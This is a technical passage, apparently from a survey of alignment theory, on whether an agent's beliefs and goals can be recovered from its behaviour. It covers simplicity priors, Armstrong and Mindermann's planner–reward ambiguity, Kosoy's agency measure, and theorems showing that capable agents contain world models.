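*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example of how much a program's length depends on the language. A computer has the results of a million coin tosses built in, and prints them when its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, the computer runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. This machine can do everything an ordinary one can, but it can also produce those million random bits from a one-bit program.

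Description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. If the observer fixes the language before the test, a long enough record makes the constant unimportant. But an interpreter for one ordinary programming language, written in another, usually takes thousands of bits, so this guarantee is of little use for a record of 1,000 binary actions. Even a long record does not help if the observer picks the language after the test, because the language can have the record built in.

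Müller tried to identify natural machines using the idea that unnatural ones are hard to imitate. The strange machine can imitate an ordinary one if we put a 1 in front of every program, but an ordinary machine needs all million bits to imitate the strange one. He imagined a random walk from machine to machine. Each step feeds the current machine a random bit and moves to the machine it now imitates. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

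A random walk from each machine to one it imitates does not settle into stable long-run probabilities. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines in which the first imitates the second with probability 1/2, the second imitates the third with probability 3/4, and the next probabilities are 7/8, 15/16 and so on. A walk that reaches the start of the chain has a 29% chance of never leaving it. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

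Müller also gives a more general argument. Relabelling any machine's outputs by a computable rule produces a machine that is just as easy to imitate, so it must be just as natural. Each machine has infinitely many relabelled versions, and they cannot all have the same positive probability. In the two-door problem, someone could use "A" for the left door on some days and the right door on others, in an arbitrary pattern. "Always open A" would then be a short description of what we would call an arbitrary sequence of doors. Müller concludes that any attempt to define simplicity without choosing a machine will run into this ambiguity.

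Leike and Hutter consider a more modest test, which requires short translations in both directions between a suspect language and an ordinary one. For a dogmatic prior with $\epsilon=0.001$, their formulas give roughly these lengths, excluding fixed overheads.

| Prior built into the language | Bits to translate it into the ordinary language | Bits to translate the ordinary language into it |
|---|---|---|
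| Indifference for 1,000 steps | about 10 | 1,000 |
| Dogmatic about an arbitrary 1,000-step sequence | about 1,000 | 10 |
| Dogmatic about always pulling the first lever | a few dozen | 10 |

The test excludes the indifference prior and the dogmatic prior for arbitrary behaviour. Leike and Hutter point out that we must still choose the ordinary language. That seems tolerable when two explanations differ by hundreds of bits, since few people would propose a language with the agent's actions built in. It is more serious when they differ by only ten or twenty.

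### Simple behaviour has simple contrived explanations

The last row of the table is a problem in any language, because "Always pull the first lever" is a short policy, so its dogmatic prior is also short. The same is true of an agent that does nothing.

Suppose the agent has seen that the second lever gives a reward of 0.9, but still pulls the first lever 1,000 times for 0.2. An explanation with an ordinary prior and a desire for reward predicts the wrong action every time. The explanation with a dogmatic prior takes a few dozen more bits to describe but gets every action right, so a penalty for length will not exclude it. Such explanations shouldn't always be excluded, because some agents really are superstitious. But the agent may instead like the first lever for its own sake, or it may want the larger reward and be unable to break a habit. These explanations are about as short, so simplicity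 does little to help us choose between a false belief, an unusual goal and a fault in planning.

### Goals and planning faults

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations, so it would also contain any false beliefs about the world. The observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy $\pi$, and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$. Testing the person on more tasks would not help, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

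Some pairs that fit are absurd:

- The planner follows $\pi$ whatever the reward function is, and the reward is always 0.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function is $R_\pi$, which pays 1 for following $\pi$ and 0 otherwise.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is $-R_\pi$.

The theorem shows that these pairs are nearly as short as any pair that fits. A program can run the planner from the shortest fitting pair on that pair's reward function to get $\pi$, and then wrap $\pi$ as a planner that ignores its input. This program is only a few bits longer than the shortest pair. The other two pairs work in the same way. The proof assumes that the programming language can express such operations briefly, which is true of ordinary languages.

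Under the same assumption, simplicity can barely distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. If $(p,R)$ fits the policy, so does the pair with reward function $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying $p$. The two reversals add only a few bits to the description.

The two-door problem has a version of this in which the agent makes no planning errors. Suppose an agent gains 10 for finding the hazard, loses 100 for opening the safe door, and thinks each signal is right with probability 0.15. It expects the hazard behind the door that the signals favour, so it opens that door after a lead of two and walks away after a lead of one, as the original agent does. This explanation swaps two payoffs and replaces 0.85 with 0.15, so it is as short as the correct one. If the agent could see what it found and play again, it would soon learn how the signals work,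 but a single round can't distinguish the two explanations.

Because of these mistakes, someone who wants to help the person could do much worse than necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem of Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a helper adopts, there is a reward function under which its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) is at least half the maximum possible. Without assumptions about the planner, the observer cannot rule out that reward function.

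Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding a penalty for running time, but the planner that ignores its input runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each absurd pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex also fails, because the observer can use one absurd pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

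### Does the argument prove too much?

The theorem shows that the absurd pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, but not that they are shorter than the reasonable one. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, and each absurd pair took 20 bits more, an observer who halved a pair's probability for every extra bit would favour the reasonable pair over each absurd one by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann must therefore also claim that the reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest one. They call this a conjecture and give three informal arguments for it.

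The first argument is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must include the size of such effects in every case. The second argument is that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and even the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair must also include answers to these questions about what is rational. The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate goals from mistakes without finding one.

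One critic replied that similar arguments would show that simplicity cannot find the laws of physics, since we could replace the laws with a list of everything that happens, and the true laws are also complicated and hard to find. The critic added that the reasonable pair of planner and goals should be compared with the shortest way of producing the behaviour, not judged by its absolute complexity. If a person's behaviour really comes from a planner and a set of goals, describing them may be the shortest way to generate it.

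A standard identity helps here. Since the pair determines the policy, up to a constant

$$K(p,R)=K(\pi)+K(p,R\mid\pi),$$

where the last term is the number of bits needed to specify the pair for someone who already has the shortest program for the policy. The intricacy of human biases is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture, because much of it already shows in the policy. The differences in judgement are better evidence. If nothing in a person's behaviour settles whether a certain habit is a mistake or a taste, the answer takes extra bits. How many depends on whether the shortest program has separate parts for goals and planning, which seems doubtful for human brains but plausible for some machines.

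This objection also doesn't address the reversed goals. Physicists mostly want predictions, and a theory with two cancelling minus signs predicts just as well as one without them. But a helper who adopts the reversed reward function will do the opposite of what the person wants. We could prefer the version with fewer minus signs, but in a language whose basic operation is to minimise, that would be the reversed version.

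### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People often agree about what others want and when others have made mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. For example, most people assume that someone who fails to reach a goal did not want to fail, and that it is reasonable to pay more for better chocolate but not because of a social security number. Behaviour cannot establish these assumptions, because the absurd pairs fit any behaviour as well as the sensible ones do.

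In one of their examples, Alice must decide whether to match Bob's bet at poker. Bob can beat her only with one very unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. She matches the bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose. An observer who assumes that poker players want money will choose the first explanation. An observer who knows how Alice reached her decision could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, but would still have to assume what each part of her thinking represents.

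The assumptions need to be neither too strong nor too weak. Many methods assume that people choose better actions more often and make errors at random, so someone who makes the same mistake every time will appear to want its result. A rule that excludes only the three absurd pairs is too weak, because it still allows slightly altered versions of them. A practical approach to judging coherence is to state the normative assumptions along with the permitted priors and utilities, so that others can see which of them the verdict depends on.

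### Kosoy's measure of agency

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure that compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of achieving it. The rules and aim of chess are short, for example, but a program that plays well must be long or do a lot of computing. That gap is a reason to describe the program as trying to win.

In one version, a policy $\pi$ has a score of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$, according to $U$ and $\zeta$, satisfies

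$$K(\pi')\ge K(U)+D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+g.$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is a standard prior that favours simple environments, and $D$ is the relative entropy, which measures in bits how badly $\zeta$ fits a world drawn from $\zeta_0$. So $\zeta$ must give non-negligible probability to every world that has non-negligible probability under $\zeta_0$. If $\zeta$ gives some of those worlds no probability, $D$ can be infinite.

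Demanding simple beliefs and goals gives the agent that always pulls the first lever a low score whatever it believes, because its policy is only a few bits long. The measure also rules out a utility function that only rewards following $\pi$, because such a function takes about as many bits as $\pi$. The two-door agent scores low too, since a rule about a lead of two is short. A low score therefore does not mean that an agent is incoherent, and small problems are unsuitable for this test.

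Kosoy argued that the observer cannot cheat by writing the policy into the prior, but the penalty $D$ seems too weak to prevent this. If $\zeta$ leaves a share $w$ of its weight on $\zeta_0$, then $D$ is at most $\log_2(1/w)$. A dogmatic prior with $\epsilon=0.001$ leaves a share of about 0.001 on ordinary beliefs, so its penalty is at most 10 bits, however complicated the policy is. Suppose the prior is dogmatic about an arbitrary sequence of 1,000 actions, and the agent always expects more than $\epsilon$ from following the sequence. Any policy that does as well must reproduce the sequence, which takes about 1,000 bits. The sequence then scores nearly 1,000, minus the bits needed to describe a simple utility function.

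The penalty corresponds to the last column of the earlier table, where the dogmatic prior appears to get only a small penalty. We could also penalize the length of the program that turns $\zeta_0$ into $\zeta$, which is about $K(\pi)$ bits for a dogmatic prior. The arbitrary sequence would then score about zero, and an agent that did well under $\zeta_0$ itself would incur no such penalty.

If $\zeta$ is computable, a short program can derive an optimal policy from $\zeta$ and $U$, so penalizing their full length would leave every policy with a score near zero. The version above avoids this problem because no computer can calculate $\zeta_0$ exactly. For more realistic agents, Kosoy adds the time and memory used to prepare and run a policy to the length of its program. A short program that derives the best chess moves from the rules would then count as complex because of the time or memory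 it needs.

A later version assigns a probability to each utility function:

$$\Pr(U)\propto\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well as the agent by } U)}.$$

A utility function is likely if it is simple and few random policies do as well by it as the agent does. Whether this excludes contrived explanations depends on how we draw those policies. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 binary actions, and the sequence can be described in 300 bits. If every sequence is equally likely, a random policy matches the agent with probability $2^{-1000}$, and a contrived utility function that rewards exactly this sequence gets a weight of about $2^{-300}\times2^{1000}=2^{700}$. A sensible 200-bit utility function by which one random policy in $2^{500}$ does as well as the agent gets only $2^{-200}\times2^{500}=2^{300}$. If shorter policies are more likely, the agent's own policy has a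 probability of about $2^{-300}$, and the contrived function loses its advantage.

Kosoy also conjectured that a policy with a high enough score has an essentially unique prior and utility function, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's view. She later said that her formal statement was probably false, though another version might be true.

### Sampling priors as well as rewards

Several of these ideas suggest a graded measure of coherence. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the observer guesses that a mouse wants cheese, predicts what a mouse with that goal would do, and measures how well the prediction fits. The reward-sampling measure for visible states doesn't require guessing a goal. It divides the probability that random rewards lead to a given policy by the policy's probability under uniform sampling. For hidden states, we could compute the same ratio by drawing both a prior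 and a utility function at random and solving for the best policy.

In the two-door problem with one signal, $q=0.85$ and no option to walk away, suppose the agent is equally likely to want safety or the hazard. The table gives the coherence scores for three ways of drawing its prior probability that the hazard is on the right.

| Policy | Always 0.5 | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Half the time certain, otherwise uniform |
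|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Oppose the signal | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Always open left | 0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Always open right | 0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

If many agents start out certain, and are equally likely to be certain of either side, ignoring the signal becomes the more coherent policy. An observer would have to justify the distribution of priors before the scores meant much. The observer would also have to decide how likely different signal accuracies are and whether to include worlds that punish unusual actions.

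Larger problems need a baseline other than counting. With two actions and two possible observations, a ten-step policy must specify an action after each of 1,023 histories, which gives $2^{1023}$ policies. A classifier could estimate the ratio, as in the work on visible states, but solving enough random POMDPs to train it would be slow. Uniform sampling also makes every policy with a short description look remarkable, even one that always pulls the first lever.

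Weighting everything by simplicity does not avoid these choices. Suppose we draw priors, utility functions and policies with probabilities that halve for each extra bit in their description. Drawing a prior and a utility function and then solving for the best policy is one way of generating a policy with a program, so it cannot make any policy more than a constant factor more likely than drawing policies directly would. It cannot make any policy much less likely either, because a utility function that rewards following the policy takes only a few more bits to describe than the policy itself. Every policy would therefore score within fixed limits, and the measure would barely distinguish a skilled planner from an arbitrary sequence. Limiting utility to a few outcomes would not remove the lower limit if dogmatic priors were still allowed. The observer has to restrict both priors and utility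 functions, or penalize computing time as Kosoy does.

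## Can beliefs be recovered from an agent that succeeds at many tasks?

The agent that avoids the second lever acts optimally given its beliefs, but it earns only 0.2 per pull when it could earn 0.9. This shortfall is its regret, which depends on how the levers actually work, not on what the agent believes about them. A false prior therefore reduces the agent's reward by an amount an outsider can measure, as long as the agent faces a task where the prior leads it to choose a worse action.

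An observer can use this by setting an agent many tasks, checking that it does nearly as well as possible on all of them, and working out what it must have got right. Suppose the lever agent's task is to say correctly whether ten pulls of the second lever would give any reward. Its prior leads it to say no, which is wrong. An agent that answers every question of this kind correctly cannot be relying on that prior.

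An observer could still invent another prior, under which the agent expects ruin after any wrong answer. But that prior would have to contain all the right answers, so it would still include the facts about the levers, and anyone could learn them from what the agent says.

### Changes of choice

The basic method is to vary a task gradually and see when the agent changes its choice. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine explains it with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose drug A cures all patients with one type of a disease and no others, while drug B cures an unknown share $x$ of all patients. A tester raises the probability $\alpha$ that the patient has the first type from 0 to 1 in steps, telling the agent the value at each step. An agent that wants to cure the patient starts with drug B and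 switches to drug A when $\alpha$ reaches the agent's estimate of $x$. If it switches at 0.35, it must think that drug B cures 35% of patients.

If the agent always picks the drug with the better chance, 35% is also the true figure. If its choices never reduce the chance of a cure by more than $\delta$, the switch must still be within $\delta$ of the true figure.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this idea into a general theorem. It describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The tester can alter any variable, for example by fixing its value, choose at random between two alterations, and hide some of the agent's observations. If the agent makes the best decision under every such change, its decisions determine all the arrows and probabilities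 among the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, the tester can recover an approximate network. The errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and weak causal links may be missing.

The proof repeats the method from the drug example. The tester mixes two alterations that call for different decisions and finds the mixture at which the agent switches decisions. Since the tester knows the agent's utility, each switch gives an equation for one unknown probability. The tester starts with the direct causes of the utility, then moves to their causes, and so on.

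The agent has to know about causes, not just correlations, because the tester can change how things work. Levine's example is a thermostat that someone has connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the temperature drops, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner running, which makes the room even colder. An agent that kept the room comfortable after any such rewiring would have to keep track of what each device did.

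The theorem has exceptions. An agent that maximises expected utility can ignore a variable that affects how much an outcome varies but not its average, so nothing about that variable can be inferred from the agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt show that such cases require an exact coincidence in the probabilities.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to see every variable, but it makes other strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent makes a single decision, which cannot change the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change the environment, such as a robot that handles tools and products in a factory. The theorem also assumes that the tester tells the agent about every alteration. The AI Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal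 world model* calls this unnatural, because real agents have to notice changes with their own senses. A real agent might understand the heating perfectly and still fail because it didn't know that someone had rewired it.

### Betting on how often something happens

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or several such lists of which the agent can complete any one, and its depth is the length of the longest list. An agent has regret $\delta$ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

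Suppose the tester wants to know the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The tester gives the agent a goal that involves trying this $n$ times, returning to $s$ after each attempt. Before it starts, the agent must commit itself to one of two results:

- If its first action is $a$, it achieves the goal only if at most $k$ of the attempts lead to $s'$.
- If its first action is some other action $b$, it achieves the goal only if more than $k$ of them do.

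The agent cannot influence how many attempts lead to $s'$, so it should commit to the more likely result. For ten attempts and $p=0.3$, the chances are as follows.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Better commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | more than $k$ |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | more than $k$ |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | at most $k$ |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | at most $k$ |

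If the tester raises $k$ one step at a time, an optimal agent switches to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches the median number of successes, which is always within 1 of $np$. If the agent switches at $k^*$, the tester can estimate $p$ as $k^*/n$. In the table, the agent switches at 3, so the estimate is 0.3.

An agent that isn't optimal may be able to make the worse commitment near the switching point, but not far from it. With a regret of 0.1, it must make the better commitment in every row of the table, because the worse one is always less than 0.9 times as likely to succeed. With a regret of 0.5, it can make either commitment at $k=2$ and $k=3$ but must make the better one at $k=1$ and $k=4$, so it switches at 2, 3 or 4.

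A goal with $n$ attempts has depth $2n+1$. Writing $d$ for the depth, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $p=0.3$, $\delta=0.1$ and the agent makes 100 attempts, the depth is 201 and the error is at most about 0.05. If the agent has only a tenth of the best achievable chance of success ($\delta=0.9$), the error is at most 0.15 with 100 attempts and below 0.015 with 10,000. An agent that usually fails can therefore still reveal accurate probabilities, provided it meets this low standard on very long goals.

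The bound is less useful for rare events. With $p=0.001$, 100 attempts and $\delta=0.1$, the error could be about 0.003, three times the probability, so an agent could meet the standard while treating such an event as impossible.

Agents that care only about the next state may reveal nothing about how likely each transition is. To reach a target in one step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that the best choices for all such goals put no limit on any individual transition probability.

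They tried a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to any of them, but the method still worked well on average.

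This experiment suggests that the method can recover false beliefs. For the least experienced agents, using goals of depth 600 reduced the average error only from 0.157 to 0.155, so most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. The experiment does not test whether competent agents must have a model of the world, because Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn a model and plan with it.

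Richens and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for beliefs. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same method recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. Savage's axioms require an agent to rank all its options consistently, whereas this version needs only its first choice for each goal and allows for some bad planning. Unlike the original theorem, however, this version assumes that the agent has a model. The model must also have no traps, so this version doesn't cover the lever agent, which believes in permanent ruin.

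### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that cannot see the whole state.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action, then makes the attempts, succeeds half the time, because the chances of the two results add up to 1. Its regret is therefore never more than 1/2, although it knows nothing about $p$. An agent whose regret is below 1/2 must favour the more likely result when the two chances differ enough, so the tester can look for the value of $k$ at which its preference switches. With 100 attempts, $p=0.3$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit on the error is about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for an agent that does not randomise.

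Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. The tester can ask the agent to choose between $r$ successes in a row and $m$ failures in a row, which have chances of $p^r$ and $(1-p)^m$. If $p=0.3$, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but one success to four failures in a row. The tester can infer from these two choices alone that $p$ is between 0.276 and 0.318.

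Surprisingly, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can still achieve the goals by moving at random. Because there are no traps and no deadline, it will eventually have taken action $a$ in state $s$ as many times as the goal requires, and each time the chance of reaching $s'$ is $p$. It therefore has the same chance of success as an agent that can see the state. Only its first action requires any knowledge, and that action reveals $p$ just as before.

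Cifuentes points out that this result depends on goals that refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. If goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world, and if everything looks the same, it has nothing to predict. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities a tester could recover from goals about observations. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry, because moving at random would no longer be the best way to achieve the goals.

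In the two-door problem, suppose someone places the hazard afresh each round, and the agent must bet on whether it will be behind the left door in more than 50 of the next 100 rounds. If the agent never sees what is behind the doors, it can bet well only if a designer built in the answer or if it has learned from the results of earlier bets. Those results are observations that depend on where the hazard was, so an agent that learned from them would not have been completely blind to the hidden state.

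Even when the goals are about true states, Cifuentes's theorem recovers only how the world changes, not what the agent believes about the present state after a particular history, such as two signals favouring the left door.

### Betting on future observations

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) uses bets on what the agent will observe instead of goals about true states. These bets build on predictive-state representations, which describe an agent's situation by the probabilities of what it would observe if it took various sequences of actions, without referring to hidden states. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) explains that such a description only has to preserve the differences between histories that affect future observable outcomes.

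In the two-door problem with $q=0.85$, beliefs of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 that the left door is safe correspond to probabilities of 0.5, 0.745 and 0.829 that the next signal will favour it. Someone who knows how accurate the signals are can calculate the belief from the prediction, and check the prediction over many runs without opening a door.

In Nayebi's simplest bet, the agent predicts whether an event will happen if it takes a given sequence of actions, and wins if it is right. The best answer depends only on whether the event's probability is above or below 1/2. An agent therefore gives the same answer about the left door after hearing one signal favouring that door as after hearing two.

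Nayebi gives an example in which even combining many bets of this kind does not reveal the exact probability. An agent starts in one of two states that look the same, and the probability that it is in the first is $r$. From then on, whatever it does, it sees only 0s if it started in the first state and only 1s if it started in the second. Every event it could bet on includes the run of 0s, the run of 1s, both or neither, so the event's probability is $r$, $1-r$, 1 or 0. If $r$ is above 1/2, the best answer is yes when the event includes the run of 0s and no otherwise. An agent for which $r$ is 0.6 and one for which it is 0.9 therefore answer every bet the same way.

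Richens and colleagues could use simple bets because the agent could repeat the same transition. They in effect compared $p$ with different thresholds by asking about more than two successes out of ten, then more than three. This does not work in Nayebi's example, because the first 0 or 1 determines all the later ones. The two-door problem has the same difficulty, because the hazard stays in the same place from one signal to the next.

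Nayebi's solution is to let the agent choose between winning if the event happens and winning a lottery with known odds. The tester offers $K$ lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning,

$$\lambda_k=\frac{k-\tfrac12}{K},\qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

and estimates the probability of the event as the share of lotteries that the agent turns down. With ten lotteries, the chances are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An agent that thinks the next signal has a 0.745 chance of favouring the left door turns down the seven lotteries up to 65%, so the estimate is 0.7. If it thinks the chance is 0.829, it turns down eight and the estimate is 0.8.

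If the agent's average regret on these threshold bets is $\bar\delta$, Nayebi proves that

$$\text{mean squared error}\le 2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

The averages cover all the histories and events the tester asks about. The result also holds for agents that randomise. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the mean squared error is at most 0.0225, so the typical error is at most 0.15.

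The error is large relative to the regret because mistakes about probabilities reduce the agent's payoff only slightly in these bets. If an agent overestimates a probability by $e$, it chooses wrongly only when the lottery's odds fall in a range of width $e$, and it then loses about $e/2$ on average. Its average loss over all the lotteries is therefore about $e^2/2$, or 0.01 for an error of 0.14. To guarantee a typical error below 0.05, the tester would need more than ten lotteries and an agent with an average regret of about 0.001.

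Threshold bets resemble the comparisons with coin tosses that Savage used, and they have the same weakness. The confident agent, which is 80% sure that the left door is safe but cares more about payoffs when the right door is the safe one, again chooses as if it gave the two doors even odds. If the hazard is equally likely to be behind either door, this agent has no regret, even though it doesn't believe the true probabilities. Zero regret therefore shows only that an agent's choices match those probabilities.

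### What memory has to keep apart

Nayebi also proves a result about memory that does not involve estimating any probabilities. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, the agent will bet the same way after both and do badly after at least one.

For example, an agent might have heard "left, left, left" or "right, right, left". The probability that the left door is safe is 0.995 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. Suppose the agent remembers only the last signal, which is "left" in both cases, and has to bet on whether it would find the left door safe if it opened it. If it always bets yes, it has no regret after the first history, but a regret of $1-0.15/0.85$, or 0.82, after the second. Its average regret is 0.41, and betting no or randomising would increase it.

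In general, if an event has a probability of at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ after the other, an agent that confuses them has an average regret of at least

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

For the two histories above, $\gamma=0.35$. If an agent's average regret is 0.01, it can confuse such pairs in at most about 2.4% of the tester's bets.

The condition that both histories end with the same observation excludes agents that store information in their surroundings, such as the one that pushes a pebble.

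Kaelbling and colleagues showed that a belief state is enough for optimal action. Nayebi shows that an agent needs at least some of the information in it, but only the part that affects the bets, so a tally of signals would be enough. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and remember nothing unnecessary, they must make the same distinctions between histories, though they may store those distinctions in completely different ways. To find out how an agent stores them, we would have to look inside it.

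### What these results take for granted

The agent has to adopt the tester's goals. If the lever agent keeps pursuing reward, it will refuse to touch the second lever, whatever goal the tester gives it. Nor can the tester ask a monkey looking for food or a firm looking for profit to succeed at most three times in ten attempts. These methods are best suited to computer programs that follow instructions, and perhaps to people in a laboratory.

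The tester must also ask many questions. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 attempts per goal, the tester can find each switching point in about seven questions by halving the range each time, or about 14,000 questions in all. The agent must answer each one from the same starting point, without having learned anything from the others. This is possible with a program that can be restarted, but not with a person. If the agent randomises, the tester also learns little from a single answer about how often the agent would give it. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments Richens and Everitt's method would need if each one gave only a single sampled action.

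A more basic difficulty is that the tester has to know the agent's regret is low. Regret compares the agent's result with the best achievable one, which depends on the probabilities the tester is trying to recover. In the drug example, the tester cannot tell whether the agent switched at the right point without knowing how often drug B works. They could find out by giving the drug to many patients, but then they would not need to infer it from the agent's choices.

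The tester can avoid measuring regret by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally on its own beliefs, as in the second version of the theorem by Richens and colleagues. But a test of coherence is supposed to determine whether the agent acts that way. The theorems about competence are therefore more useful for checking whether an agent knows facts that the tester has already established than for discovering what it believes.

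Finally, the tests must check whether the agent can tell the relevant histories apart. Suppose an event is certain after 99% of histories and impossible after the rest. An agent that always bets on the event has an average regret of only 0.01, although it cannot predict when the event won't happen. Nayebi therefore requires the tests to include a reasonable share of bets where yes is clearly right and a reasonable share where no is clearly right.

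Even perfect performance on every goal in one environment does not fully reveal an agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. In a house where a lamp and a heater always come on together, for example, the agent need not know which triggers the other until someone cuts the wire between them. A perfect score is also consistent with a contrived prior that is accurate about everything the tester asked but predicts disaster after some action that never came up. Such a prior would lead to very different behaviour once that action became useful.

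## Do inferred beliefs predict what an agent will do in new situations?

Two agents can behave identically in one situation and differently in the next. The trusting agent and the doubtful agent open the same doors when the gain is 10, but when it falls to 5, only the trusting agent still opens a door after two agreeing signals. An observer who had seen them only with the original payoffs could not have predicted this difference.

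Those agents differ in both beliefs and utilities, and at least one of them is wrong about the signals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an easier problem, in which the observer knows the agent's utility, and the agent maximises it and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the situation observed so far. Even then, the observer often cannot determine from the agent's behaviour what it will do when conditions change.

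Some researchers follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing beliefs to a system when this helps to predict its behavior. A bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps us guess what bears might do as the climate changes. These researchers make no claim about what goes on inside the bear.

### Structural causal models

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule that determines each one from its direct causes and hidden factors. The model also assigns probabilities to the hidden factors. These probabilities play much the same role as the prior over hidden states in a POMDP.

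An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the rules that determine other variables unchanged. This differs from observing that value. If patients with high blood pressure respond better to a treatment, some unrecorded difference between patients may cause both the high blood pressure and the better response. In that case, raising another patient's blood pressure would not make the treatment work better.

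A belief, in this framework, is any statement of probability that follows from the agent's model, such as "this treatment has an 80% chance of working". The agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the consequences of every available decision there. In symbols,

$$\hat P_d(v)=P_d(v)\quad\text{for every decision } d,$$

where $v$ stands for the values of all the visible variables, $P_d$ gives their true probabilities after decision $d$, and $\hat P_d$ gives the agent's. The agent that avoids the second lever is not grounded, because it is wrong about what that lever pays.

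### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's main example, an agent chooses between treatments A and B and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Patients come in five equally common types. Everyone can see whether a patient's blood pressure is high, but not which type the patient is. The agent is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment works for patients with high and with low blood pressure.

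The agent then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure high. The table gives two models the agent might have.

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers without the drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | on B | on B | on B |
| 2 | low | on B | on neither | on A |
| 3 | low | on A | on B | on A |
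| 4 | high | on both | on both | on both |
| 5 | low | on neither | on B | on A |
| Recovery rate | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, but an agent with the first model will choose B and an agent with the second will choose A. The models are the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was high anyway. They differ for the other three types because the data do not show how these patients would respond if their blood pressure were high.

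The observer can still work out limits on what the agent expects. On treatment A, one patient in five had high blood pressure and recovered, and these patients will also recover with the drug. The three types with low blood pressure might all recover or all fail to, so the agent must expect A to work for between 20% and 80% of patients. By the same reasoning, it must expect B to work for between 40% and 100%.

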